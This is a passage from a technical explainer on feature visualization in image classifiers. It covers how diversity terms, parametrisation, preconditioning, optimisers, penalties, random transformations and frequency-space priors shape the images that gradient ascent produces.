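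For class outputs, it is hard to tell which features of the final image came from the starting image. The final images keep the colour scheme and general layout of the average photograph they start from, so a blue sky in the result may be little evidence that the unit needs one. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, and the procedure returns one image per cluster, so getting ten images is not evidence that the unit has ten facets. The paper leaves the true number as an open question.

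### Switching off part of the network

Wei's team had produced images of different facets a year earlier by altering the network and leaving the start random. In a ReLU network, the gradient passes only through neurons that are on. The team collected the fc7 activations of a class's training images, grouped them into "styles", and noted which neurons were on in each style. They then forced a style's on-off pattern onto fc7 during the ascent on the class score. The images for one class differed in scale, viewing angle, colour or content, depending on the style.

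The objective is still the class score, and a cluster only determines which neurons stay on. *Feature Visualization* is therefore slightly inaccurate in summarising this as optimising for the centres of the clusters.

Wei and colleagues note that the class score is a weighted sum of the fc7 activations. If two sets of activations both make "terrier" the top class, any blend of them does too, so no low-scoring region separates two styles of terrier at that layer. The separation arises in pixel space, because averaging the pixels of two photographs does not average their fc7 activations.

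The method maximises a different function from the unit's actual activation. Neurons that the style switches off might have lowered the score, so the finished image should be run through the unaltered network before anyone calls it a facet of the unit. The images also look natural partly because a prior pulls each patch towards patches of real photographs, which for class images came from the same class. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the method showed only two facets per class output and has no systematic way to find the rest.

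### Rewarding difference

Both approaches need a collection of images to say what the facets might be. *Feature Visualization* does without one by optimising several images at once and adding a term that rewards them for being different. The measure of difference comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another. For each image, one computes the Gram matrix of a layer,

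G_ij = Σ_p f_i(p) f_j(p),

where f_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. An entry is large when channels i and j are strongly active at the same places. The diversity term is then

C = −Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} vec(G_m)·vec(G_n) / (‖vec(G_m)‖ ‖vec(G_n)‖),

where m and n run over the images and vec writes a matrix as one long list of numbers. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices. The ascent maximises C, with some weight, together with the activations of all the images.

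G sums over positions, so it records which channels are active together but not where. Suppose two channels are both active with strength 1 at a single position. All four entries of G are then 1, wherever that position is. If the channels are instead active at separate positions, the off-diagonal entries fall to 0, and the cosine between the two matrices is 0.71. The diversity term therefore rewards a change of texture but not moving an eye across the picture. This makes it a sensible choice for finding facets, since position varies anyway.

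In GoogLeNet, the diversity term brought out four kinds of curved pattern for one unit and several types of ball for a unit in a higher layer. But the term rewards any detail that makes the images' Gram matrices differ, even if the detail leaves the unit's activation unchanged. *Feature Visualization* reports that unrelated details such as eyes appeared in the images as a result. The differences can also be unnatural. The images for the ball unit did not separate footballs cleanly from golf or tennis balls the way a person sorting photographs would.

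Nguyen and colleagues point out that requiring two images to differ means deciding by how much and by which measure, which is difficult. They list other ways to get different images, such as adding noise at every step or maximising a second unit as well. Maximising "bird" together with "apron" gives a different bird from maximising "bird" together with "candles", though the second unit contributes some of the difference.

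### A batch with a minimum distance

Cadena and colleagues answer the "by how much" part of that question by letting the activation decide. They optimise a batch of images x₁, …, x_n to maximise

Σ_i a(x_i) + α Σ_i log P(x_i) + λ min_{i≠j} d(x_i, x_j).

P(x) is the probability of an image under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images. The distance d compares the activations that two images produce in the convolutional layer just below the unit. Each image covers only the patch that one neuron sees, and its norm is fixed. The search is repeated with λ doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and the largest λ that keeps the average activation above 90% of the maximum is chosen.

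They use the distance between the closest pair of images because a high average distance does not require the images to cover all the possibilities. For example, if the ring of maxima is treated as a circle of radius 1, two groups of three identical images at opposite points have the same average squared distance as six evenly spaced images. The minimum distance is 0 in the first arrangement and 1 in the second.

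One test used a model of a complex cell that combined several striped filters. Its response stayed above 80% of the maximum for every position of the stripes but was highest at one. Without the distance term, four of six images started from random noise ended at that best position. With λ = 2, the six images spread evenly over all positions. If the response had been equal at every position, random starts would have spread out without the distance term. Uneven responses are enough to gather the images at the best position if the ascent runs long enough, and the unit then seems sensitive to where the stripes fall.

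Many units in VGG-19, a convolutional classifier, respond strongly to very different images. For all 256 units in the layer conv3_1, adding a term that rewards distance between images at least doubled the minimum distance, and for some units increased it a hundredfold, while reducing activation by no more than 10%. In a copy of the network with random weights, the images could not become nearly as diverse, so this property comes from training.

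The largest ratios need care because they compare the batch with images optimised without the distance term. If those images nearly coincide, dividing by the tiny distance between them gives a huge factor. A 10% loss also allows more variation than it might seem to, since two images that each give a linear unit 90% of its maximum can be nearly 52° apart. The argument therefore needs the random-weights network, as well as a simple linear-filter cell that Cadena and colleagues ran for comparison. The 90% threshold is based on visual inspection.

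Two types of tolerance stood out. Texture detectors respond to a pattern such as a dark grid wherever its lines fall. Shape detectors need their pattern in a particular place but accept changes in its size, colour or exact outline. To tell them apart, Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of images from a batch, rescaled each average to the original norm and measured its activation. Each rescaled average is the midpoint of a constant-norm path between two solutions. The activation stayed high for shape detectors, so their images seem to belong to one connected region. It dropped substantially for texture detectors, but their images are not necessarily separate peaks, because sliding the grid sideways may lead from one to another without a drop.

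The early layers of ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs and about as accurate, gave less diverse batches and almost no texture detectors of this kind. Ordinary activation maximisation would probably have missed this difference, because it produces one strongly activating image per unit for either network. The experiments cover only continuous changes, such as shifts and distortions, in the early and middle layers, so they do not establish whether a minimum distance would separate a shop front from a shelf of fruit.

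### What a set of runs supports

If one run ends at a red pepper and another at a green one, with similar activations, the unit responds to both. Inferring that it responds to nothing else is much riskier, because the runs can miss other facets. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a facet that 5% of random starts lead to. If no noise image leads to a facet, only a different kind of start or objective can find it.

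As with the two-facet unit, how often a facet appears among the runs does not measure how strongly the unit responds to it or how often it occurs in photographs. A feature that appears in every run may come from the prior or the type of noise, which all the runs usually share, rather than from the unit. Changing the prior and the noise type as well as the seed is a better test than adding seeds. For images from a diversity term, one can remove a suspicious detail, such as an eye, and see whether the activation falls.

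Recent work has used repeated runs, but few studies measure how much the results vary across seeds. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* treats this variation as a useful way to explore what a class output has learned. But its six runs all began from the same noise image, so they probably stayed near that starting point and would seldom reach a distant facet of the class.

In Bladon and Bent's runs for the brain's face area, activation varied, but less than legibility did. Their clearest face, with an eye, brow, nose and mouth, was not the image with the highest activation. They therefore recommend looking through a set of runs and choosing a representative image instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the image weaker evidence, because someone who expects a face and picks the most face-like result will make the region look more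 selective than the runs showed. Printing the whole set, with the activation beside each image, avoids this problem.

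## How the choice of parametrisation changes the result

Two searches can maximise the same activation from the same starting image and still end at different images, because one adjusts the pixel values and the other adjusts some other set of numbers. A parametrisation x = g(z) can change the result in four ways:

- *Reach*: g may be unable to produce some images.
- *Speed*: the image may change faster in some directions than in others.
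- *Basin*: from the same starting image, the ascent may head for a different local maximum.
- *Start*: random values of z may give a different kind of starting image from random pixels.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* has a similar list, but it replaces starting images with parametrisations of things other than flat pictures, such as the texture of a 3D object rendered from a new random angle at every step.

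### What one step does to the image

The Jacobian J is a table with one row per pixel value and one column per adjustable number. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which x_i changes as z_j increases. By the chain rule, the gradient of the activation with respect to z is Jᵀ∇a, so a step of plain gradient ascent is Δz = ηJᵀ∇a. If the step is small, the image changes by about J times Δz:

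Δx ≈ ηJJᵀ∇a(x)

With pixels, J is the identity matrix and this is the ordinary step η∇a. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the same matrix for the limit of very small steps, though for training models rather than making images.

The activation still rises, by about η‖Jᵀ∇a‖², but usually not by the steepest route through pixel space.

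If g only rotates the coordinates, JJᵀ is the identity and plain gradient ascent takes the same path. *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) shows more generally that, for very small steps, a change of coordinates that preserves the method's own measure of distance leaves its path unchanged. Describing an image by its spatial frequencies is also a rotation if the transform preserves lengths, so it doesn't affect plain gradient ascent unless someone rescales the frequencies.

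Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix so that ascent moves faster in some directions than in others. A linear map g with Jacobian J preconditions the gradient by the fixed matrix JJᵀ. Conversely, any symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues can be written as JJᵀ for some linear map.

For other maps, JJᵀ depends on the current image. Li and colleagues give the example of squaring each number, x_i = z_i². JJᵀ then multiplies each pixel's gradient by 4x_i, so a pixel at brightness 0.81 moves 81 times as fast as one at 0.01 with the same gradient, and a pixel at 0 never moves.

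### Fast and slow directions

Take an image of two pixels and suppose that the gradient is (1.0, −0.6). The unit would respond more if the first pixel were brighter and the second darker. We can describe the same gradient by its component along the sum direction, (1, 1)/√2, and its component along the difference direction, (1, −1)/√2:

- sum: (1.0 − 0.6)/√2 = 0.283
- difference: (1.0 + 0.6)/√2 = 1.131

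The ratio is 1:4, so plain ascent mostly increases the contrast between the neighbours, which is the finest detail that two pixels can show.

Now suppose the search adjusts a sum coordinate and a difference coordinate, and g multiplies the difference coordinate by 0.25 when it builds the image. The gradient with respect to that coordinate shrinks to 0.25 × 1.131 = 0.283. g then multiplies the resulting step by 0.25 again, so the image changes by 0.283η in the sum direction and 0.071η in the difference direction, a ratio of 4:1.

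In pixels, the step changes from η(1.0, −0.6) to η(0.25, 0.15). The second pixel now gets brighter, although that alone would lower the activation. For the same distance moved in pixel space, the activation rises a little under half as fast.

*Feature Visualization* recommends scaling spatial frequencies so that they all have equal energy, and removing the correlations between colours. The images seemed much better and developed faster, though according to the article a fair comparison is difficult because each version has its own best settings. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, the same change helped with style transfer, which had worked well almost only with VGG networks. With the objective unchanged, another network gave attractive results once the search adjusted rescaled frequencies instead of pixels.

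### Adam applies the scale once

Many researchers use the optimiser Adam instead of plain gradient ascent. For each coordinate, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. According to *Adam* (2014), multiplying the gradients by a constant does not change the step, and the learning rate α roughly limits the step's size. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) describes this ratio as roughly ±1 for each coordinate. A coordinate's steps get smaller when its gradient keeps changing sign.

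In the two-pixel example, Adam moves the unscaled sum and difference coordinates by about α each, a ratio of 1:1. When the difference is scaled by 0.25, both coordinates still move by about α, but the image's difference changes by only 0.25α, so the ratio becomes 4:1. Plain ascent changes the ratio by a factor of 16 because it applies the scale twice, once to the gradient and once to the step. Adam cancels the scaling of the gradient, so the ratio changes by only a factor of 4.

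Both methods give 4:1 here only because of the numbers chosen. With a scale of 0.1, plain ascent would give 25:1 and Adam 10:1.

In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) find the same halving of the exponent for values written as a product of L factors. If the factors are equal in size, a value x changes at a speed proportional to |x| to the power 2(L − 1)/L under plain gradient steps. The power is (L − 1)/L under steps that use only the gradient's sign, which they treat as a stand-in for Adam. With two factors, as in the squaring example, the brighter pixel changes 81 times as fast as the darker one under plain gradient steps, but only 9 times as fast under sign steps. Their experiments train networks, but this calculation also applies to pixels.

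Adam also depends on the choice of axes, even when plain gradient ascent does not. If Adam adjusts the two pixels directly, its first step is (α, −α), which changes the difference between them but not their sum. *Feature Visualization* reports a similar effect in full-sized images. When distance is measured by the largest change to any one pixel, the direction of steepest ascent contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient.

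The article explains its method in terms of steepest ascent, but its images come from 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. The scales therefore affected those images less than the JJᵀ formula implies.

### Which basin the ascent enters

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates the effect on basins of attraction with an example that minimises both (x² − 1)² and (y² − 1)². Each variable can end at 1 or −1, so there are four equally good solutions.

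The downhill direction is −4x(x² − 1) for x and −4y(y² − 1) for y, which is (1.092, −0.396) at the starting point (0.3, −0.1). When x and y are separate variables, x rises to 1 and y falls to −1.

Now write x = u + s and y = v + s, and let the search adjust u, v and the shared number s. The downhill direction for s is the sum of the other two, 1.092 − 0.396 = 0.696. Since s adds to both variables, the first step is about

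η(1.092 + 0.696, −0.396 + 0.696) = η(1.79, 0.30).

Now y moves up instead of down. It soon crosses zero, and then its own gradient also pushes it up, so the pair ends at (1, 1).

This parametrisation changes only the basins of attraction. The four solutions stay where they were, and any pair (x, y) is still reachable. A change that x and y share is now three times as fast as an equally large change in opposite directions, so if x and y start very close to zero, they nearly always end with the same sign. With separate variables and randomly drawn signs, they do so only half the time.

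The article used this idea for animations in which the objective shifts gradually from one neuron to another. It gave all the frames a shared image, usually of lower resolution, and added a separate full-resolution image for each frame. This made eyes and other landmarks line up from frame to frame. The optimisation for the final animation also penalised differences between neighbouring frames, so its smoothness is not due to sharing alone.

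### Where the search begins

Drawing z at random usually gives a different kind of starting image from drawing the pixels at random. If g is linear and the numbers in z are independent with variance 1, the starting images have covariance JJᵀ. The same matrix determines how fast gradient ascent changes the image in each direction, so the starting images vary most in the directions where the search is fastest.

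Changing the starting images alone can change how often the search reaches the higher peak of the two-facet unit from earlier. With the angle θ spread evenly between 0° and 90°, 57% of the starts fell below the border at tan θ = 1.25 and led to the higher peak. If g shrinks the second coordinate of every starting image to a quarter of its value, and the search then rescales the image to the fixed norm, a start lies below the border when 0.25 tan θ < 1.25, or θ < 78.7°. The share of starts in the higher peak's basin then rises to 87%.

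For this unit, the change comes entirely from the starting points. The gradient points along one axis on each side of the border, so slowing the second coordinate during the ascent does not move the border. In general, a new parametrisation changes both the starting points and the borders, and a comparison that draws fresh noise in each parametrisation mixes the two effects. One can separate them by picking a starting image and solving for the z that produces it.

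*Feature Accentuation* (2024) comes close to such a comparison because it starts every search from a photograph. The method exaggerates whatever a unit responds to in the photograph, while a penalty keeps the result similar to the original in an early layer of the network. In GoogLeNet, adjusting pixels tended to produce adversarial noise, while adjusting rescaled frequencies produced changes that a person could recognise. Different starting images cannot explain this difference. However, the comparison relied on visual judgement and used the most natural-looking result from six penalty strengths for each parametrisation.

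The same paper found that when the search starts from a photograph, a learning rate that works from noise can move the image far from that photograph in the first few steps, and the image may never return to it.

### Maps that keep the maxima

If g gives each z its own image, reaches every permitted image, and is continuous in both directions, then z is a local maximum of the activation exactly when its image is. In *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022) prove more generally that a map adds no false local maxima, whatever the objective, if and only if it is *open*, meaning that small changes to z can reach all the images near g(z). The map with the shared number s is open, even though many choices of u, v and s give the same pair.

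An open map can still add points where the search stalls. Levin and colleagues mention x = z³, which is invertible but has a slope of zero at z = 0. If the activation is x, increasing x always raises it. But starting from z = −1 with η = 0.1, a thousand steps only bring z to about −0.003, and the steps keep getting smaller. The map adds no such points where J has as many linearly independent columns as there are pixel values, because Jᵀ∇a is then zero only if ∇a is zero.

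Keeping the set of maxima does not mean keeping the result. Let a(x) = −(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)², with 0 standing for black. Every image on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 is a global maximum, and the problem has no other peaks. Starting from an almost black image, (0.0001, 0.0001), small steps end at different points on the line:

| What the search adjusts | Final image |
|---|---|
| Pixel values, plain gradient steps | (0.20, 0.40) |
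| Pixel values, equal steps for both pixels (roughly Adam) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Pixel values with the second one scaled by 0.25 | (0.80, 0.10) |
| Numbers whose squares are the pixel values | (0.01, 0.50) |

All four searches have converged to the same activation. With plain gradient steps and a linear map, the search ends at the maximum nearest to the start, using a distance that gives more weight to changes in directions where the search moves slowly. Li and colleagues prove a similar rule for a wider class of maps, including squaring. Their distance depends on the map and the start but not on the objective.

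The limit on the image also has to stay the same. If a researcher maximises a linear unit w·x but fixes the norm of z instead of the norm of the image, the best image is proportional to JJᵀw instead of w. For w = (1.0, −0.6) and the scaled difference coordinate, this is a multiple of (0.25, 0.15). Both pixels have the same sign, so the picture would not show that the unit responds to a contrast.

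### Maps that leave images out

When z has fewer numbers than the image, small changes to z can move the image only along combinations of the columns of J. The search stops when Jᵀ∇a = 0, meaning the pixel gradient ∇a is perpendicular to all of these directions. Some other change to the pixels might still raise the activation, but small changes to z cannot produce it.

The smallest example is a two-pixel image in which one number z sets both pixels, x = (z, z), so every reachable image is a uniform grey. For a unit that computes x₁ − x₂, the gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), the only direction in which the image can change. The search therefore stops immediately from any starting point, and the resulting grey image gives no information about the unit.

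*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which removes free parameters more selectively. MACO describes the image by the strength and phase of each spatial frequency, fixes the strengths at values typical of natural images, and adjusts only the phases. For a linear unit with weights w, the best image it can reach has the phases of w and the fixed strengths. Two linear units that differ only in how strongly they weight each frequency would therefore give the same image, and its balance of coarse and fine detail would come from the natural images used to set the strengths.

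*Feature Accentuation* included MACO in its comparison, taking the frequency strengths from the starting photograph. MACO's images were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those from rescaled frequencies, and the paper suggests this was because the search was too constrained.

A restricted set of images can also cross itself. Levin and colleagues describe such a curve, which we can write as x = (t² − 1, t³ − t), where t is the only adjustable number. Both t = −1 and t = 1 give the image (0, 0). Suppose that the activation is x₁ + x₂. At t = −1, the curve runs perpendicular to the gradient and the activation has a local maximum. At t = 1, the activation is still rising. Searches that start below t = 1/3 all end at the image (0, 0), while a search that starts at t = 0.5 passes through the same image and keeps climbing.

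So for some maps, the final image alone is not enough to tell whether the search had to stop there, because another z that produces the same image might allow it to continue. Levin and colleagues point out that the map from a neural network's weights to the function it computes is not open for the usual activation functions, so false local maxima are possible. A CPPN is parametrised by its weights in this way, although the theorem concerns the whole function and not its values on a grid of pixels.

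### A penalty moves the maxima

A penalty and an invertible rescaling of the parametrisation can both suppress fine detail. The penalty does this by changing the objective, so even a long search ends at a different image, while the rescaling changes only the path gradient ascent takes on the same objective.

Consider a unit whose activation is highest at the image (1.0, −0.6), with 0 standing for mid-grey:

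a(x) = −½(x₁ − 1)² − ½(x₂ + 0.6)²

At the grey image (0, 0), the gradient is (1.0, −0.6), as in the earlier example. If we subtract the penalty 0.75(x₁ − x₂)², the maximum moves to (0.4, 0), and every search ends there regardless of how long it runs.

Without the penalty but with the difference coordinate scaled by 0.25, the maximum stays at (1.0, −0.6). Starting from grey with η = 0.02, plain gradient ascent covers 99% of the distance in the sum direction after 228 steps, but only 25% in the difference direction, which needs about 3,700 steps to reach 99%. After 228 steps the image is (0.40, 0.00) to two decimal places, the same as the penalised maximum. A researcher who stopped there could not tell from the image whether a penalty or slow progress in the difference direction had reduced the contrast.

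*Feature Visualization* distinguishes between blurring the image and blurring the gradient. Blurring the image at every step effectively penalises high frequencies, and it removes real edges along with the noise. Blurring the gradient is preconditioning, which slows the growth of high frequencies but still lets them build up if the gradient consistently reinforces them.

A penalty on z combines both effects, because how heavily it penalises each image depends on g. With the scaled difference coordinate, a penalty on ‖z‖² is 16 times as large for a difference as for an equally large sum. Jacobs and colleagues give a case in which even the type of penalty changes. If each value is a product of two numbers, x = mw, then penalising m² + w² is equivalent to penalising 2|x|, which favours images in which many values are exactly zero.

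### Does preconditioning only speed up the ascent?

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* left open whether preconditioning only speeds up gradient ascent or also affects which local maximum it reaches. The article reported that ordinary ascent seemed to keep improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it might just be slow to converge. But with every other prior switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it may also affect which maximum the search reaches.

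Neither observation is conclusive. A search that is still improving may end at a different image. We would expect a difference in speed alone to produce the second observation in a run of limited length. For example, the image from the scaled search above had little contrast after 228 steps, even though the unit has a single maximum that any search would eventually reach.

The examples show that preconditioning can change which image the search reaches. It can lead the search into a different basin, as in the shared-number example. Even when there is only one basin, it can lead to a different point in a connected set of equally good images. This may be common in trained networks, since Cadena and colleagues found many units in VGG-19 that respond almost equally strongly to very different images. For such units, running the searches longer would not make them reach the same image.

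Later comparisons have mostly looked at how the images differ. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) tried to recover the objective from the finished image. Image quality differed notably between the pixel, plain-frequency and rescaled-frequency parametrisations, but the objective could be recovered equally well from all three. An image that looks poor may therefore contain as much information about the unit as a clear one.

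A direct test would express one starting image both as pixels and as frequencies, then run plain gradient ascent with small steps in each until neither activation rises. If the two resulting images still differed, the path check described earlier could help to show whether they lie on separate peaks or on one connected ridge. However, the pixel search may take impractically long to converge. Researchers still use frequencies because they give clearer images. Zhu and Cangelosi used them for all the images in their 2025 comparison of four networks.

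## Optimising the pixels directly

Adjusting pixel values without any prior usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, where the network classifies the final image as a bell pepper but a person sees only fine speckle. *Feature Visualization* reports that a better step size does not solve the problem. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects appears, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

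The speckle raises the activation very effectively. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, which introduced MACO, a search over rescaled frequencies on the vision transformer FlexiViT reached a class score of 12.4 without random transformations, but only 3.2 with them.

### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from how convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Many layers use a stride of 2, meaning the filter moves two pixels at a time. Along a row, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, then pixels 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Away from the ends, every even-numbered pixel feeds two outputs and every odd-numbered pixel feeds one. If all the weights are 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions, the same overlap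 gives a grid of 4s, 2s and 1s. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, so with 2-by-2 windows, three positions in four receive no gradient. Each step of the ascent adds these patterns to the image.

*Feature Visualization* found checkerboard patterns in the gradient after every strided convolution and pooling layer, and treats them as an important part of a still incomplete explanation for high-frequency noise. These patterns cannot fully explain the noise. A standard vision transformer cuts the picture into patches that do not overlap, so every pixel feeds the same number of outputs. Yet the MACO paper found far more high-frequency energy in a vision transformer's class images than in photographs, even with rescaled frequencies. It did not find this excess in VGG, an older network with several pooling layers.

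The number of pixels also matters, because tiny changes to all of them add up. Suppose a linear unit takes as input the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, with weights of +0.01 and −0.01. If every value moves in the direction of its weight by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255 = 5.9. A random pattern of the same strength typically changes it by only 0.015, because most of the contributions cancel. Deep networks behave like linear units over small regions, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) cites this as a reason why so many unnatural images cause extreme activations. It also notes that the gradient is rarely zero anywhere in the image, so areas unrelated to the main object fill with patterns too.

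Yosinski and colleagues tentatively attribute the fine grain of these changes to the statistics of photographs, in which coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five with the highest had 5.4, a factor of 17. To use both, a unit in the next layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the ascent would then change fine detail faster.

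A classifier with two inputs illustrates the effect. Suppose a coarse contrast averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fine contrast has means and a standard deviation 17 times smaller. If the noise is normal and independent, the most accurate linear classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which is 1 for the coarse contrast and 17 for the fine one. This classifier is right 92% of the time, and gradient ascent on its score produces 17 times as much fine contrast as coarse.

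### Penalties and blurring

*L2 decay* multiplies the image by a number slightly below 1 at every step, which has the same effect as a penalty on ‖x‖². It prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. But for a linear unit, the result is just a fainter picture of the weights, with the same balance between coarse and fine detail. One of Yosinski and colleagues' published settings used strong decay without blurring, and its images tended to show high-frequency patterns. If the decay is too strong, the ascent fails.

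*Total variation* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For each colour, with x_{i,j} the value in row i and column j, it is

TV(x) = Σ_{i,j} √[(x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})²]

and the search maximises a(x) − λTV(x). For a single row of pixels, this is just the sum of the absolute differences. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7. A row with one sharp edge, four 0s followed by four 1s, has a total variation of 1, and so does a smooth ramp from 0 to 1. Some versions leave out the square root. The edge then still costs 1, but the ramp costs only 1/7, so the penalty favours blurred edges over sharp ones.

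Both versions penalise real texture, such as fur or narrow stripes, much as they penalise noise. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe any penalty R as a hidden assumption about images. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is the most probable one under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so adding the penalty amounts to assuming that images occur with probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). With total variation, the result is smooth partly because of this assumption, and they warn that it may be too smooth.

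*Blurring* the image every few steps suppresses fine detail more selectively than decay does. Most of Yosinski and colleagues' published images come from a setting with a Gaussian blur of width 1 every four steps. If that width is a standard deviation in pixels, one blur leaves 95% of a wave 20 pixels long but only 1.4% of stripes one pixel wide. If the ascent adds equal amounts of both between blurs, the image settles with about 1,350 times as much of the long wave as of the stripes. Blurring doesn't change uniform brightness, so something else has to limit it, and the same setting also includes a very weak decay.

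A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, so it preserves edges better than blurring does. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a slight improvement.

Yosinski and colleagues also tried to keep the background empty by setting unimportant pixels to zero. They chose either the pixels whose colour values were closest to zero or those that contributed least to the activation. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would take one forward pass per pixel, or 51,529 passes for a 227 by 227 image, so they estimated it by multiplying each of the pixel's three colour values by its gradient, adding the products and taking the absolute value. One of their settings zeroed the 90% of pixels with the smallest contributions. This leaves a sparse picture of the important regions, but setting a large share of pixels to zero made the images harder to interpret.

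Yosinski et al. (2015) tried 300 random combinations of settings for decay, blurring and two kinds of clipping, and chose four that complemented one another. For the "gorilla" unit, for example, some emphasise fine texture and others broad shapes. The researchers recommend looking at all four together. Because the unit is the same each time, the differences also show how much of an image's style comes from the prior.

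### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Instead of penalising fine patterns directly, a search can require the image to work under small changes. It then maximises the average activation over a set of random transformations τ,

E[a(τ(x))],

by applying a new random transformation at each step.

For a linear unit, random shifts are equivalent to blurring the gradient. Averaging the gradient over all shifts of up to 16 pixels to either side keeps 83% of a wave 100 pixels long, but only 3% of stripes one pixel wide, because moving the stripes by one pixel reverses them. Shifts also counteract the checkerboard by moving the image relative to the network's grid, so a pixel that feeds two outputs at one step may feed only one at the next. In the single-row example, the gradient of 2, 1, 2, 1 averages to 1.5 at every pixel.

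Rotation and scaling add to this, particularly away from the centre. At 100 pixels from the centre, a 5° rotation moves a point by about 9 pixels and a 5% scaling moves it by 5. Such changes disrupt a pattern that repeats every few pixels.

However, the search now favours patterns that tolerate the transformations. If a unit responds only at one exact angle or scale, the images will not show how narrow its response is. Deeper networks also tend to need more and stronger transformations. The MACO paper reports that the 2017 method did not work on modern architectures, no matter how many transformations were used.

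### Frequencies and colours

*Feature Visualization* generates its images by adjusting spatial frequencies instead of pixel values. Frequencies can describe every image that pixels can, so the search still covers all possible pictures.

Nearby pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and how similar depends mainly on the distance between them, not on their position in the picture. When this holds, the strengths of different spatial frequencies are uncorrelated, so we can rescale each frequency separately to give a typical photograph equal energy in all of them. In an image 224 pixels wide, the lowest-frequency wave completes one cycle across the picture and the highest-frequency wave completes 112. The strength of a wave in photographs is roughly proportional to 1/frequency, so the highest-frequency wave gets a scale of about 1/112 relative to the lowest. As explained earlier, plain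 gradient ascent in effect applies this scale twice and Adam applies it once.

Red, green and blue values tend to be correlated, because a brighter spot is usually brighter in all three, and using Fourier frequencies does not remove this correlation. To remove it, one can measure the colours' covariance matrix C in the training images and factor it as C = LLᵀ, where L has zeros above the diagonal (a Cholesky decomposition). The search then adjusts three uncorrelated numbers u and computes the colour as Lu.

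Suppose two colours, red and green, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A plain gradient step in decorrelated coordinates changes the colours in proportion to C times the gradient, where C is their covariance matrix. If the gradient is (1, 1), so that more of both colours would raise the activation, the step is proportional to (1.9, 1.9). If it is (1, −1), so that more red and less green would raise it, the step is proportional to (0.1, −0.1). The search therefore changes brightness 19 times as fast as the contrast between the two colours. This produces more natural colours, but they are weaker evidence of what the unit prefers.

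### The 2017 recipe

Unless a caption says otherwise, the images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in the colour-decorrelated Fourier space. Before computing the gradient at each step, the procedure transforms the image as follows:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
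4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Combining the rescaled frequencies with the transformations gave better images than using either alone. The method has no explicit penalty on the image, and it doesn't need photographs as starting points or a trained generator. The only information it takes from photographs is their typical frequency content and colour correlations.

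### Repeated parts and missing wholes

Even with these priors, pixel-based images mostly show textures and parts repeated across the frame. A "bell pepper" image typically contains several pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper.

One explanation is that the network has learned only the parts. If shiny green skin is enough to distinguish a pepper from the other 999 classes, training puts little pressure on the network to learn the pepper's outline as well.

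The other possibility is that the network has learned the whole object but gradient ascent does not find it. Each pixel changes according to its own gradient, and an extra patch of skin raises the activation almost wherever it forms. Turning scattered patches into one pepper would mean erasing some and rebuilding them elsewhere, which might lower the activation along the way. The search could then get stuck at a local maximum, even though an image of a whole pepper would produce a higher activation.

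The images give mixed evidence on whether classifiers learn how the parts of an object or scene are arranged. Yosinski and colleagues point to images of beetles whose structure spans more than 100 pixels, and conclude that the network encodes a jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs. Wei's team produced an image of a monastery with domes above and doors below, which also suggests that a classifier can learn a layout. However, researchers usually choose such examples because they look good, so these images do not show how common this knowledge is.

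The objective alone can also cause repetition. ResNet-50 calculates its class scores from the average of its last layer over a 7-by-7 grid. If pepper skin contributes 1 at each grid position it covers, a single pepper covering nine positions scores 9/49, or 0.18, while a frame full of skin scores 1, even if the network can recognise a whole pepper. CaffeNet does not average this way, so this cannot explain its repeated peppers. Cropping small regions at random during the search has a similar effect in any network, because each crop has to activate the unit on its own.

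Repeated parts therefore do not prove that a network ignores shape. A more direct test would be to cut a photograph of a pepper into tiles, shuffle them and measure how far the class score falls.

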